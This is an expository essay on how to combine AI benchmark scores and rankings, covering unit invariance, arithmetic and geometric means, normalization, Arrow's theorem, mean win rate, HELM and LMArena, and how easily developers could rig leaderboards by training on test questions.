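Averaging hazard grades can put two systems in the wrong order by average violation rate, even when one system's grades are at least as high on every hazard and higher on some. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 4% of responses for each of two hazards. System S has violation rates of 1.9% and 5.9%, which earn Very Good and Good. System T has 2.1% for both, which earns Good twice. S therefore has the higher average grade under any numbering that gives better grades higher numbers. Yet if the two hazards have equally many test prompts, 3.9% of S's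 responses violate the standard, compared with only 2.1% of T's. Anyone comparing average violation rates should average the rates themselves and convert to a grade only at the end.

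## Averaging scores from different metrics

Scores from different metrics have separate units, and we can change one unit without changing the others. Suppose model A scores 80 on one metric and 2 on another, while model B scores 70 and 10. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 41 to 40. If we make the second metric's unit ten times smaller, its scores become 20 and 100, and B has the higher mean, 85 to 50.

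B has the higher geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores) in either unit, 26.5 to 12.6 before the change and 83.7 to 40 after it. Changing the unit multiplies both models' geometric means by √10, so it can't affect their order.

Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives a real example from the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, acidifying pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per hectare, while pollution that over-fertilizes water and soil rose from 306 to 310 kilotons of phosphorus. The average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255. But a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much of this damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the phosphorus figures could equally be written as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. With those figures, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650.

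### Which averages survive a change of units

Economists worked out most of the relevant theorems while studying how to rank policies by their effects on many people's well-being. Policies correspond to models, and people to metrics. The theorems assume a rule that ranks models completely and consistently, whatever their scores, and that compares any two models using only their own scores. They often add two further conditions. The Pareto condition requires that a model with a higher score on every metric ranks higher. Continuity requires that if one model ranks strictly above another, it still does after any small enough change in their scores.

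If metrics share a unit but have separate, arbitrary zeros, the order of two systems' weighted arithmetic means doesn't depend on the choice of unit or zeros. Elo ratings from two different contests meet this condition if both use the 400-point formula, because a one-point lead then changes the odds of winning by the same factor in both. The permitted rescalings are *ax* + *b*ᵢ, where *a* is positive and the same for every metric, and *b*ᵢ can differ. If A scores *x*ᵢ on metric *i* and B scores *y*ᵢ, the gap between their weighted means is the sum of *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ). Rescaling multiplies this sum by *a*, and each *b*ᵢ cancels, so the order stays the same.

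d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, show that no other rule survives these rescalings if the Pareto condition and continuity hold. The weights can't be negative, and at least one must be positive. If the rule also treats the metrics as interchangeable, the weights are equal and the proof no longer needs continuity.

The proof for equal weights goes back to John Milnor. Suppose one model scores 1 and 5 on two metrics and another scores 4 and 2. Since the metrics are interchangeable, we can sort each model's scores, which gives 1 and 5 against 2 and 4. Shifting a metric's zero doesn't affect the ranking, so we can subtract 1 from both first scores and 4 from both second scores, which leaves 0 and 1 against 1 and 0. Sorting again makes the two models identical, so they tie. Repeating these steps shows that any two models with equal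 totals tie. If one model has a higher total, subtracting the surplus in equal parts from its scores produces a tie, so by the Pareto condition the original model ranks higher.

Suppose each metric has a true zero but its own unit, like speed and memory capacity. The permitted rescalings are *a*ᵢ*x*, and taking logarithms turns each multiplication into the addition of log *a*ᵢ. This shifts the zero of each metric separately, so d'Aspremont and Gevers can apply the previous result to the logarithms. The rules that remain are weighted sums of logarithms, which rank models in the same order as weighted geometric means. The theorem requires strictly positive scores, continuity, and a stricter Pareto condition, under which a model also ranks higher if it scores higher on one metric and lower on none. Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch applied similar results to environmental indices in 2004.

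The restriction to positive scores matters because a model that scores zero on any metric has a geometric mean of zero, so scores of 0 and 100 tie with scores of 0 and 1. If scores can also be negative, the only rules left are "dictatorial" ones, which rank models by a single metric and ignore the others. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) reports that Tsui and Weymark proved this in 1997.

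When each metric has a separate interval scale, with its own unit and zero, the only possible rules are still dictatorial. Amartya Sen found in 1970 that such scales provide no more usable information than separate ordinal scales. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a simple proof. Comparing two models uses only two numbers per metric, and some rescaling *ax* + *b* converts any two numbers into any other two in the same order. So the comparison can depend only on which model leads on each metric, not on the size of the lead.

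With two metrics, it follows that one of them decides the ranking whenever they disagree about which of two models is better. However large the leads, either the same metric must prevail every time or the models must always tie. Suppose model P scores 1 and 4, Q scores 3 and 3, and R scores 2 and 1. If these disagreements always produced ties, P would tie with both Q and R, which is impossible because Q beats R on both metrics.

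| Scales of the metrics | Permitted rescalings | Rules that survive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit, separate zeros | *ax* + *b*ᵢ | Weighted arithmetic means | Pareto, continuity |
| Separate ratio scales, positive scores | *a*ᵢ*x* | Weighted geometric means | Strict Pareto, continuity |
| Separate ratio scales, scores of any sign | *a*ᵢ*x* | One metric decides | Pareto, continuity |
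| Separate interval scales | *a*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ | One metric decides | Pareto, continuity |

When all the metrics share the same scale, we can combine their scores in more ways. For example, if they share an ordinal scale, we can rank models by their lowest or second-lowest score. If they share a ratio scale, we can use arithmetic means, geometric means, and many other rules. Permitted rescalings don't change the rankings these rules produce, but that doesn't show that the rules weigh the metrics correctly.

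### Weights as exchange rates

In the opening example, A leads by 10 on the first metric and B leads by 8 on the second. If one original unit of the second metric is worth *w* units of the first, A's total lead is 10 − 8*w*, so A ranks higher when *w* is below 1.25. Equal weights make *w* equal to 1 with the original unit but 10 with the smaller one, which is why changing the unit reversed the ranking. Dividing the second metric's weight by ten when the unit changed would have kept A ahead.

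The weights in an arithmetic mean therefore set an exchange rate between units. "Equal weights" means nothing unless we state the units, but once we state both the units and the rate, the comparison no longer depends on a hidden convention. Metrics are commensurable if we know such a rate from another source. For example, the rate of ten kilotons of nitrogen to one kiloton of phosphorus comes from their effects on water and soil. A firm that pays an engineer $60 an hour can convert minutes saved into dollars and subtract the price of the model. But we have no comparable basis for deciding how much acidification is as bad as a kiloton of phosphorus, so the designers of environmental indices often take their weights from opinion polls or expert judgement.

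The weights in a geometric mean are exponents, and they stay the same when the units change. But they also determine what percentage change in one score offsets a given percentage change in another. With equal weights, doubling a score from 1 to 2 raises the mean as much as doubling another from 50 to 100. Welsch warns that this trade-off may not match a policymaker's view of how readily one kind of damage can make up for another. In the opening example, B has five times A's score on the second metric, and A has 1.14 times B's on the first. B has the higher geometric mean unless the second metric's exponent is less than about a twelfth of the first's. An exponent that low could be reasonable if buyers hardly cared about the second metric.

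### Metrics with different types of scale

An index might combine an ordinal grade for writing quality, an Elo rating from programming contests and a pass rate on mathematics problems. Hedden and Nebel examine a theorem about such mixtures by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya. It covers metrics that fall into two or more groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, when values can't be compared between groups. If a rule for combining the metrics meets the Pareto condition and continuity, and is unaffected when the groups are rescaled separately, it must ignore every group except one. Water-quality indices that combine temperature, on an interval scale, with masses of pollutants, on a ratio scale, have this problem.

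Hedden and Nebel's proof starts from the fact that all these scales permit multiplication by a positive constant. If a rule's ranking is unchanged by every permitted rescaling, it must therefore be unchanged when each group's scores are multiplied by that group's own positive constant. For models whose scores are equal within each group, Tsui and Weymark's theorem then implies that one group alone determines the ranking. The Pareto condition and continuity extend this result to all other scores.

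In the example, the grade and the Elo rating are enough for the theorem to apply. Hedden and Nebel set absolute scales aside, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the pass rate when it is treated as a count of problems solved. If the pass rate is treated only as an ordinal measure of mathematical ability, the theorem covers it too.

One way to avoid the impossibility is to give up continuity. A tester could rank models by grade and use the Elo rating only to break ties, but then the smallest difference in grade would outweigh any difference in rating. The tester could instead leave some pairs of models unordered. A third option is to let the majority of metrics decide each comparison, which can produce cycles. Hedden and Nebel consider restricting which combinations of scores can occur, but show that a similar impossibility holds if the models are varied enough. They are also sceptical of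 comparing dimensions directly, since it seems nonsensical to ask whether someone's knowledge exceeds their pleasure. That objection is weaker for AI metrics that affect the same buyer's costs.

Their preferred solution is to question the requirement that rankings stay the same under all these rescalings. If every score doubles, the models may have become twice as good, or we may have halved the unit. The usual framework includes only the numbers, so it can't distinguish the two cases and requires the same ranking in both.

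*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) illustrates the problem with two people whose well-being is 40 and 70 under one policy and 50 and 50 under another. A planner prefers the first policy because its total is higher. Then everyone's well-being halves, to 20 and 35 under the first policy and 25 and 25 under the second. The planner now prefers the second policy because people have fallen below a minimum level, so the worst off get priority. Halving the unit of measurement then doubles the numbers, returning them to their original values, although nobody is better off. A rule that uses only the numbers must then choose the first policy again, even though the planner still has good reason to prefer the second.

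Hedden and Nebel therefore apply rules to the underlying levels instead of the numbers that represent them. For the mixed index, a tester could assign one unit each to the step from "good" to "excellent", a gain of 100 Elo points, and a gain of 10 percentage points. Renumbering the grades wouldn't affect this rule, because it refers to the grade "excellent" and not to the number 5.

Suppose model A's writing is graded "good", its Elo rating is 1,250 and its pass rate is 82%, while model B gets "excellent", 1,200 and 75%. If the step from "good" to "excellent", 100 Elo points and 10 percentage points of pass rate are each worth one unit, B gains 1 unit from its grade, and A gains 0.5 from its rating and 0.7 from its pass rate, so A leads by 0.2. If one unit were 200 Elo points instead of 100, B would lead by 0.05. Both rules are well defined, but the tester has to justify the exchange rates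 and say what every other step between grades is worth. Hedden and Nebel show that mixed indices are possible, but they don't defend any particular rates or show that any existing index is right.

### Success rates and failure rates

Geometric means have another weakness when the scores are success rates. Suppose model C succeeds on 99% of one benchmark's items and 90% of another's, while model D succeeds on 95% of both.

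| Summary | Model C | Model D | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of success rates | 94.5% | 95.0% | D |
| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 5.5% | 5.0% | D |
| Geometric mean of success rates | 94.4% | 95.0% | D |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 3.2% | 5.0% | C |
| Geometric mean of odds of success | 29.8 | 19.0 | C |

Scoring failure instead of success changes *x* to 1 − *x*. This is not a multiplication, so the theorem about geometric means doesn't apply. With the arithmetic mean, the same model comes out ahead either way. The same is true of the geometric mean of the odds, because the switch turns the odds into their reciprocals. But these two consistent methods put different models ahead, so consistency isn't enough to choose between them.

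The purpose of the comparison can determine which average to use. If a firm has equal numbers of jobs of each kind, D fails on 5% of them and C on 5.5%, so the arithmetic mean gives the correct order. If each job requires independent successes at one task of each kind, C completes 89.1% of jobs and D 90.25%, so the geometric mean of success rates gives the correct order. If the rates instead describe two independent safeguards, and harm occurs only when both fail, the chance of harm is 0.1% with C and 0.25% with D, so the geometric mean of failure rates gives the correct order.

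### Normalization

Designers of indices often try to remove the units before averaging, for example by dividing each score by a reference system's score. In 1986, Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned computer engineers that the arithmetic mean of such ratios depends on the choice of reference, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

Suppose computer X takes 2 minutes to run one program and 8 to run another, while computer Y takes 4 minutes for each. Y's times divided by X's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. X's times divided by Y's are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases, which consistently indicates a tie. But a tie is the wrong answer for someone who runs each program once, since that takes 10 minutes on X and 8 on Y.

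Other methods use the scores of all the models in the comparison. Min–max scaling gives the worst model on each metric 0 and the best model 1. Standardizing subtracts the average score on each metric and divides by the standard deviation. With either method, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model E scores 80 and 40 on two metrics, F scores 60 and 50, and G scores 50 and 20. E has a higher average than F under both methods, but adding a fourth model, H, with scores of 0 and 45 puts F ahead of E.

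| Method | E and F before H arrives | E and F after H arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of original scores | 60 and 55 | 60 and 55 |
| Mean after min–max scaling | 0.83 and 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.88 |
| Mean after standardizing | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.61 and 0.71 |

E leads F until H is added, and then F leads E on both normalized means, although the scores of E and F have not changed. H scores zero on the first metric, which widens that metric's range from 30 points to 80, so E's 20-point lead on it counts for less. Welsch concludes that such indices are unsuitable for comparisons over time, because the averages and extremes change as new observations are added. Fixed reference values avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose them.

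Researchers who train agents to play video games often use human-normalized scores. They subtract the score of random play from the agent's score, then divide by the difference between a human tester's score and the score of random play. A score of 1 means human level, and adding another agent to the comparison doesn't change the existing scores. But how much each game counts in the average depends on the human testers' skill.

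Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on 49 games and 50 on a fiftieth, while another scores 1.2 on all 50. The first has the higher mean, 1.49 to 1.2, although it is below human level on 49 games. If the human baseline for the fiftieth game had come from a stronger player who beat random play by twice as much, both agents' scores on that game would halve. The second agent would then have the higher mean, 1.19 to 0.99. The medians would remain 0.5 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second.

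Min–max, standardized and human-normalized scores don't depend on a metric's unit or zero. Averaging them is consistent with the theorem that separate interval scales leave no acceptable average, because all three use extra information. Min–max scaling and standardizing use other models' scores, which the theorem doesn't allow. Human normalization adds two reference performances per game, and averaging the results treats the gap between them as equally valuable in every game. This sets an exchange rate between games, which needs the same kind of justification as any other exchange rate.

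### Averaging percentages

Pass rates are on an absolute scale, so they have no units to remove. Suppose a model has pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on two benchmarks. If someone picks the first benchmark with probability *w* and the second with probability 1 − *w*, then draws an item at random from the chosen benchmark, the model's chance of passing that item is *wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂. This is the weighted arithmetic mean of the two pass rates, and it is meaningful whether or not the benchmarks measure related abilities.

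If E's and F's original scores are pass rates, E is more likely to pass a randomly drawn item when *w* is above one third. With equal weights, E leads by 60% to 55%. If we instead pool 100 items from the first benchmark with 1,000 from the second, F leads by 50.9% to 43.6%. Each comparison is correct for its own way of drawing items. A firm can set the weights to match its mix of work, and if some jobs are worth more than others, it can weight each kind of job by its share of the total value.

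As with a single pass rate, this defence doesn't cover claims about ability. It also doesn't cover averages that mix pass rates with other numbers between 0 and 1, such as rescaled grades, because those other numbers are not chances of success.

### FinTrace's overall score

The overall score in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an average of this mixed kind. The researchers tested 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require calls to outside tools, such as databases of company accounts. They averaged nine metrics with equal weights. A program calculates three of them on a scale from 0 to 1: how well the model's choice of tools matches a reference solution, how few steps it takes compared with that solution, and how rarely it repeats a call. A judge model grades the other six from 1 to 5. These include the correctness of the final answer and the logic of the steps leading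 to it.

The paper describes the grades as normalized to the range from 0 to 1, but the published totals match the results of dividing each grade by 5, so the worst grade, 1, counts as 0.2. If it counted as 0 instead, the overall score of the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, would fall from 0.788 to 0.740, and the score of the bottom model, Qwen-3.5-9B, would fall from 0.412 to 0.290. The 13 models would stay in the same order, but the ratio of the top score to the bottom one would rise from 1.9 to 2.6.

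Equal weights also reward some undesirable behaviour. Qwen-3.5-9B scores only 0.109 for choosing the right tools, but it has perfect scores for taking few steps and for not repeating calls, apparently because it makes very few calls. Those two perfect scores supply more than half of its total. Cao and colleagues use this pattern to argue against judging models by efficiency alone.

They also checked whether the ranking depends on how they combined the metrics. They dropped each metric in turn, balanced the weights of different groups of metrics, and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau between the published ranking and each alternative was at least 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models switched order. The top three were always the same. Replacing the judge with a model from another family switched two pairs.

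Other methods give similar results on the published table. Min–max scaling leaves the order unchanged. A geometric mean swaps only KiMi-2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose published scores are 0.643 and 0.639. The choice of method matters little here largely because models that do well on one of the judge's metrics tend to do well on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scores at least as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no set of positive weights could put Sonnet ahead.

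All these alternatives still spread the weight over many metrics. GPT-5.4, which ranks third, has the highest average grade for correct answers, 3.00 against 2.65 for both Claude models. It would overtake Sonnet if correctness counted about 2.7 times as much as each of the other metrics, and Opus if correctness counted about 7.5 times as much. A firm that cares much more about correct answers than about how a model finds them could reasonably choose weights like these.

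## Combining rankings instead of scores

Testers who can't justify a rate for converting one metric into another can instead rank the models on each metric and combine the rankings. Accuracy, speed and a letter grade have no common unit, but each can be used to order the models.

A rule that uses only each metric's ranking of the models gives the same result under every increasing rescaling of the scores, because such a rescaling leaves the rankings unchanged. For example, testers can convert one metric's pass rates into odds and renumber the grades on another, keeping their order, without changing the overall ranking. Conversely, a rule whose result never changes under these rescalings can depend only on the rankings, because if two sets of scores rank the models identically on every metric, increasing rescalings can turn one set into the other.

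The rule discards the size of each lead. Suppose model A passes 81%, 81% and 40% of the items on three benchmarks, and model B passes 80% on each. A ranks higher on two of the three, but a firm whose jobs are split equally among the three kinds of task would complete 67% of them with A and 80% with B. The rankings would be the same if A led by 40 points on the first two benchmarks and trailed by one on the third. With many rules of this type, adding a model to the list can also change the order of two others.

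### Three rules on one table

HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, tested language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It recorded how many answers each model got right, how long the answers were, and how long the model took. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses HELM's results for three models on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
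|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% (1st) | 0.49 s (3rd) | 1.17 bytes (2nd) |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% (2nd) | 0.32 s (1st) | 2.00 bytes (3rd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% (3rd) | 0.41 s (2nd) | 1.00 bytes (1st) |

In majority comparison, the better of two models is the one that leads on more metrics. GPT-4 Turbo beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beats GPT-4 Turbo on time and length. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

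With *n* models, the Borda count gives the best model on each metric *n* − 1 points, the next *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the worst. Here each model comes first once, second once and third once, so all three have 3 points.

Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a metric, averaged over metrics. Without ties, it equals the model's Borda points divided by the maximum possible, so the two rules always rank models in the same order. All three models have a mean win rate of 3/6, or 50%. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, chose this rule because they considered averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". They acknowledged that interpreting a mean win rate requires knowing which models are in the comparison.

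Because of that dependence, adding a weak fourth model could put any of the three on top, even though their own results stay the same. Suppose the fourth model is the slowest, gives the longest answers and is right 55% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo now has 6 points, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo have 5 each, and the fourth model has 2. GPT-4 Turbo breaks the tie because it is the only one of the three that is more accurate than the fourth model. If the fourth model were instead worst on accuracy and length but took 0.36 seconds, Qwen1.5 would win. If it were worst on accuracy and time but its answers averaged 1.10 bytes, GPT-3.5 Turbo would win.

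Gordienko and colleagues found a real reversal in high school world history. They ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus fell behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place in the time ranking and left GPT-3.5 Turbo where it was. Majority comparison can't produce such a reversal, because it compares two models using only their own scores.

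### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Arrow's theorem concerns voters who rank candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated it with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters, and metrics can play the voters' part equally well. It considers five conditions:

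- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking of all the models, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pareto: if every metric puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B. Adding, removing or retraining a third model can't change it.
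- Non-dictatorship: no single metric always determines the overall order, whatever the others show.

With at least three models and two metrics, no rule that uses only rankings meets all five.

The formal logic table shows how the conditions conflict. A group of metrics is decisive if the overall ranking puts one model above another whenever every metric in the group does. The Pareto condition makes all three metrics together decisive. Suppose accuracy and time are also decisive as a pair. Both put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the overall ranking does too. Wherever the overall ranking then places GPT-4 Turbo, it agrees with one metric and contradicts the other two on some pair of models. If GPT-4 Turbo goes above GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking agrees with accuracy but contradicts time and length. If GPT-4 Turbo goes level with GPT-3.5 Turbo or lower, it is also below Qwen1.5, which agrees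 with time but contradicts accuracy and length.

By independence, this one result makes accuracy a dictator. Suppose A ranked above B overall when only accuracy favored A and all the other metrics favored B. Now take a third model, C, and scores for which accuracy ranks the models A, B, C while the other metrics put B above both A and C. Overall, A is still above B by independence, and B is above C by the Pareto condition, so A is above C. This holds however the other metrics order A and C, so accuracy alone decides that pair. Similar steps cover every other pair. The argument also doesn't need to suppose that two metrics are decisive. It can start from all three, because splitting them into one metric and two shows that one of the parts must be decisive, and a decisive pair can be split again.

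Each familiar rule violates a different condition of the theorem. Majority comparison can produce cycles, the Borda count and mean win rate violate independence, and ranking by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean of scores, which uses more than rankings, but the mean requires exchange rates between the scores.

The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. A particular benchmark produces only some combinations, and these may contain no cycles.

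### How often the problems occur

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM's MMLU results by testing every trio of six metrics on every trio of models, ignoring tiny differences in score. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Each subject had 20 trios of metrics to test on about 1,500 trios of models, so this shows that cycles are widespread but not that they are frequent. They looked for reversals by ranking the 15 most accurate models in each subject on accuracy, time and length, then adding one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this changed the order of at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15.

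A larger experiment tested how often majority comparison gives a consistent ranking. It paired 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics and tested each of the 3,486 pairings on all 57 subjects. The ranking was consistent in 93.7% of the resulting 198,702 cases. Random rankings of the same sizes would have given a consistent result in 66.6%.

How often majority comparison is consistent depends heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics in this experiment measured accuracy in slightly different ways. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, majority comparison was consistent in 99.9% of cases, but mostly because the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree and so determine the majority, which makes the result close to a plain ranking by accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was consistent in 80.8% of cases.

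### Single-peaked rankings

In 1948, Duncan Black identified a pattern, single-peaked rankings, that rules out majority cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if one can arrange the models along a line so that, on every metric, models rank steadily lower in both directions from the top model on that metric. The line might run from small models to large ones, with the fastest model at the small end and the most accurate one further along.

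Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU subject of human aging, with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier version of GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that order, the models get less accurate (85.7%, 83.4% and 76.2%) and faster (0.47, 0.41 and 0.38 seconds). The earlier GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. A different model is best on each metric, but the earlier GPT-4 is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beats GPT-4 Turbo. With three models, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model is never last. The rankings in the formal logic table are not single-peaked, because every model is last once.

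To see why the pattern prevents cycles, suppose the number of metrics is odd and no metric has ties. Let M be the middle entry when every metric's top model is listed from left to right. More than half of the metrics have their top model at M or to its left. Those metrics all rank M above every model to its right, because on each metric models rank lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. M therefore beats each of those models by a majority, and the same argument works for models to its left. If M is removed, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so another model beats all the rest. Repeating this produces a complete ranking in which every model beats all those below it.

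The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings, or 41%. That includes 411 of the 415 settings with only accuracy metrics, but just 1,015 of the 3,071 with at least one efficiency metric. The researchers broke ties alphabetically, which makes tied metrics agree with each other. With random tie-breaking, the share fell to 30%.

The condition is easy to meet when there are few models. With three models and three metrics, random rankings are single-peaked 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the HELM data. With nine models, these figures fall to 0.004% and 23%. Real metrics therefore have far more structure than chance would produce, but usually not enough for this guarantee to hold on a long leaderboard.

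A majority ranking can be consistent even without the guarantee that single-peakedness provides. In another collection of 80 datasets, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and prediction time, none was single-peaked, but majority comparison still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of them. On another 21, one model beat all the others, which is enough for someone who only wants to pick a model, although the rest of the order contained a cycle. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it.

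### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt's 2024 study measured how easily "irrelevant" changes could alter benchmark rankings. It examined seven benchmarks that averaged scores and eleven that used win rates, and compared each benchmark's instability with its diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differed between tasks.

For the benchmarks that averaged scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share *α* of the answers is kept, a model's score on the task changes from *s* to *αs* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *p* is the score on random answers and is the same for every model. This preserves the order of the models on that task but multiplies the gaps between their scores by *α*. The change is a rescaling of the form *ax* + *b* with a separate *a* for each task, so the experiment in effect tested how much the ranking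 depended on the tasks' relative scales.

The researchers searched for the values of *α* that changed the overall ranking most. They could reverse the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96.

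Some relation of this sort is inevitable, since weights can change the order of two models only if the tasks rank them differently. The size of the reversals also reflects a search for the worst case, in which noise could affect up to 99% of a task's answers. So much noise nearly deletes the task, which a firm that needs the task done wouldn't call an irrelevant change. But 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order when at least half of every task's answers had to survive. That limit lets noise at most halve a task's weight, and few testers could justify their weights to within a factor of two.

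Random answers can't affect a benchmark that uses win rates, as long as they leave each task's ranking intact. For these benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for other models whose addition would change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of this list. But seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the list had about five models and half its length was two places. The correlation with diversity was also weaker, at 0.61.

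### Training on the test

A developer can dishonestly raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to move it to the top. They assumed that the model would then score 100% on those tasks and that its other scores would not change. They did this for each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and for each of 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median over models.

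| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 subjects (40%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Majority comparison | 29 subjects (51%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 subjects (78%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

The difference arises because a huge lead on one task can make up for small deficits on several others when scores are averaged, but not when ranks are. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of ten tasks and the leader scores 70%, so the model is 100 points behind in total. Training on a task adds 40 points, so the model can overtake the leader by training on three tasks. Now suppose there are 101 models, and on every task the leader beats 95 rivals and our model beats 50, which puts our model 450 wins behind. If training on a task moves it into first place there, it gains 50 wins and the leader loses one, so it has to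 train on nine tasks to overtake the leader.

Under majority comparison, half of the tasks always suffice, because a model that comes first on half of them can't lose to any other model by a majority. The medians of 29 and 12 are the highest the rule allows, so a typical model needed half of the tasks.

These medians mostly describe models with little chance of winning honestly, whereas the developers with the most to gain are those whose models are already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would have put 0.98% of models in first place under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under majority comparison. By that standard, mean win rate is harder to game than the arithmetic mean but no harder than majority comparison. The corresponding figures on MMLU were 14%, 5% and 5%, with wide margins of error because there were so few models.

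The study also keeps the list of models fixed, which favours mean win rate. On a leaderboard where anyone can upload a model, a developer could, without cheating on any question, add weak models that rank just below its own model and just above its rival's on some tasks, like the newcomers in the formal logic example. Majority comparison and the arithmetic mean are immune to this.

Gordienko and colleagues used standard software to find exactly which set of tasks takes the least effort to train on under mean win rate in real cases, and a developer could do the same. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but this gives little protection in practice.

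### Leaderboards built from votes

On LMArena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site estimates each model's strength from the votes. These people may want different models, which creates a problem in combining their preferences that doesn't arise when metrics are used as the voters.

Suppose 60% of users prefer models A, B and C to D, E and F, and the other 40% have the opposite preference. Within each group, users are evenly divided on how to rank A, B and C among themselves, and likewise D, E and F. If every pair of models meets equally often, A, B and C each win 56% of their contests and D, E and F each win 44%, so A, B and C take the top three places. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a user who tries a leaderboard's top three models to find one they like. In this example, 40% of users would find none of their favourites in the top three. A top three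 of A, B and D would include at least one favourite for every user.

The paper draws on the principle in social choice theory that large, cohesive groups should be fairly represented in the outcome. A list chosen this way serves a different purpose from a ranking by average strength. D would be in the top three because it suits people whom A and B don't, even though C wins more contests. A company choosing one model for all its staff wouldn't need such representation and could reasonably prefer the ranking by wins.

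### When rankings are better than averages

A rule that uses only rankings ignores how far apart the scores are. A buyer who knows each task's share of the work needs that information, and without it the rule can favour a model that completes fewer jobs. But if the metrics are accuracy, seconds and bytes, averaging them requires an arbitrary choice about how much a unit of each is worth relative to the others.

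Mean win rate also introduces arbitrary exchange rates between tasks, though less visibly, because the value of a lead depends on how many other models fall within it. Among 4,507 models, a one-point lead in a crowded part of the table can add hundreds of wins, while a ten-point lead at the top may add two or three. The exchange rate therefore depends on which models people happened to submit. Majority comparison has no such hidden rate, but it treats all leads as equal, regardless of size.

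In 2025, HELM Capabilities, a newer version of HELM, replaced mean win rate with mean scores. Gordienko and colleagues report that its designers objected to mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small changes in scores.

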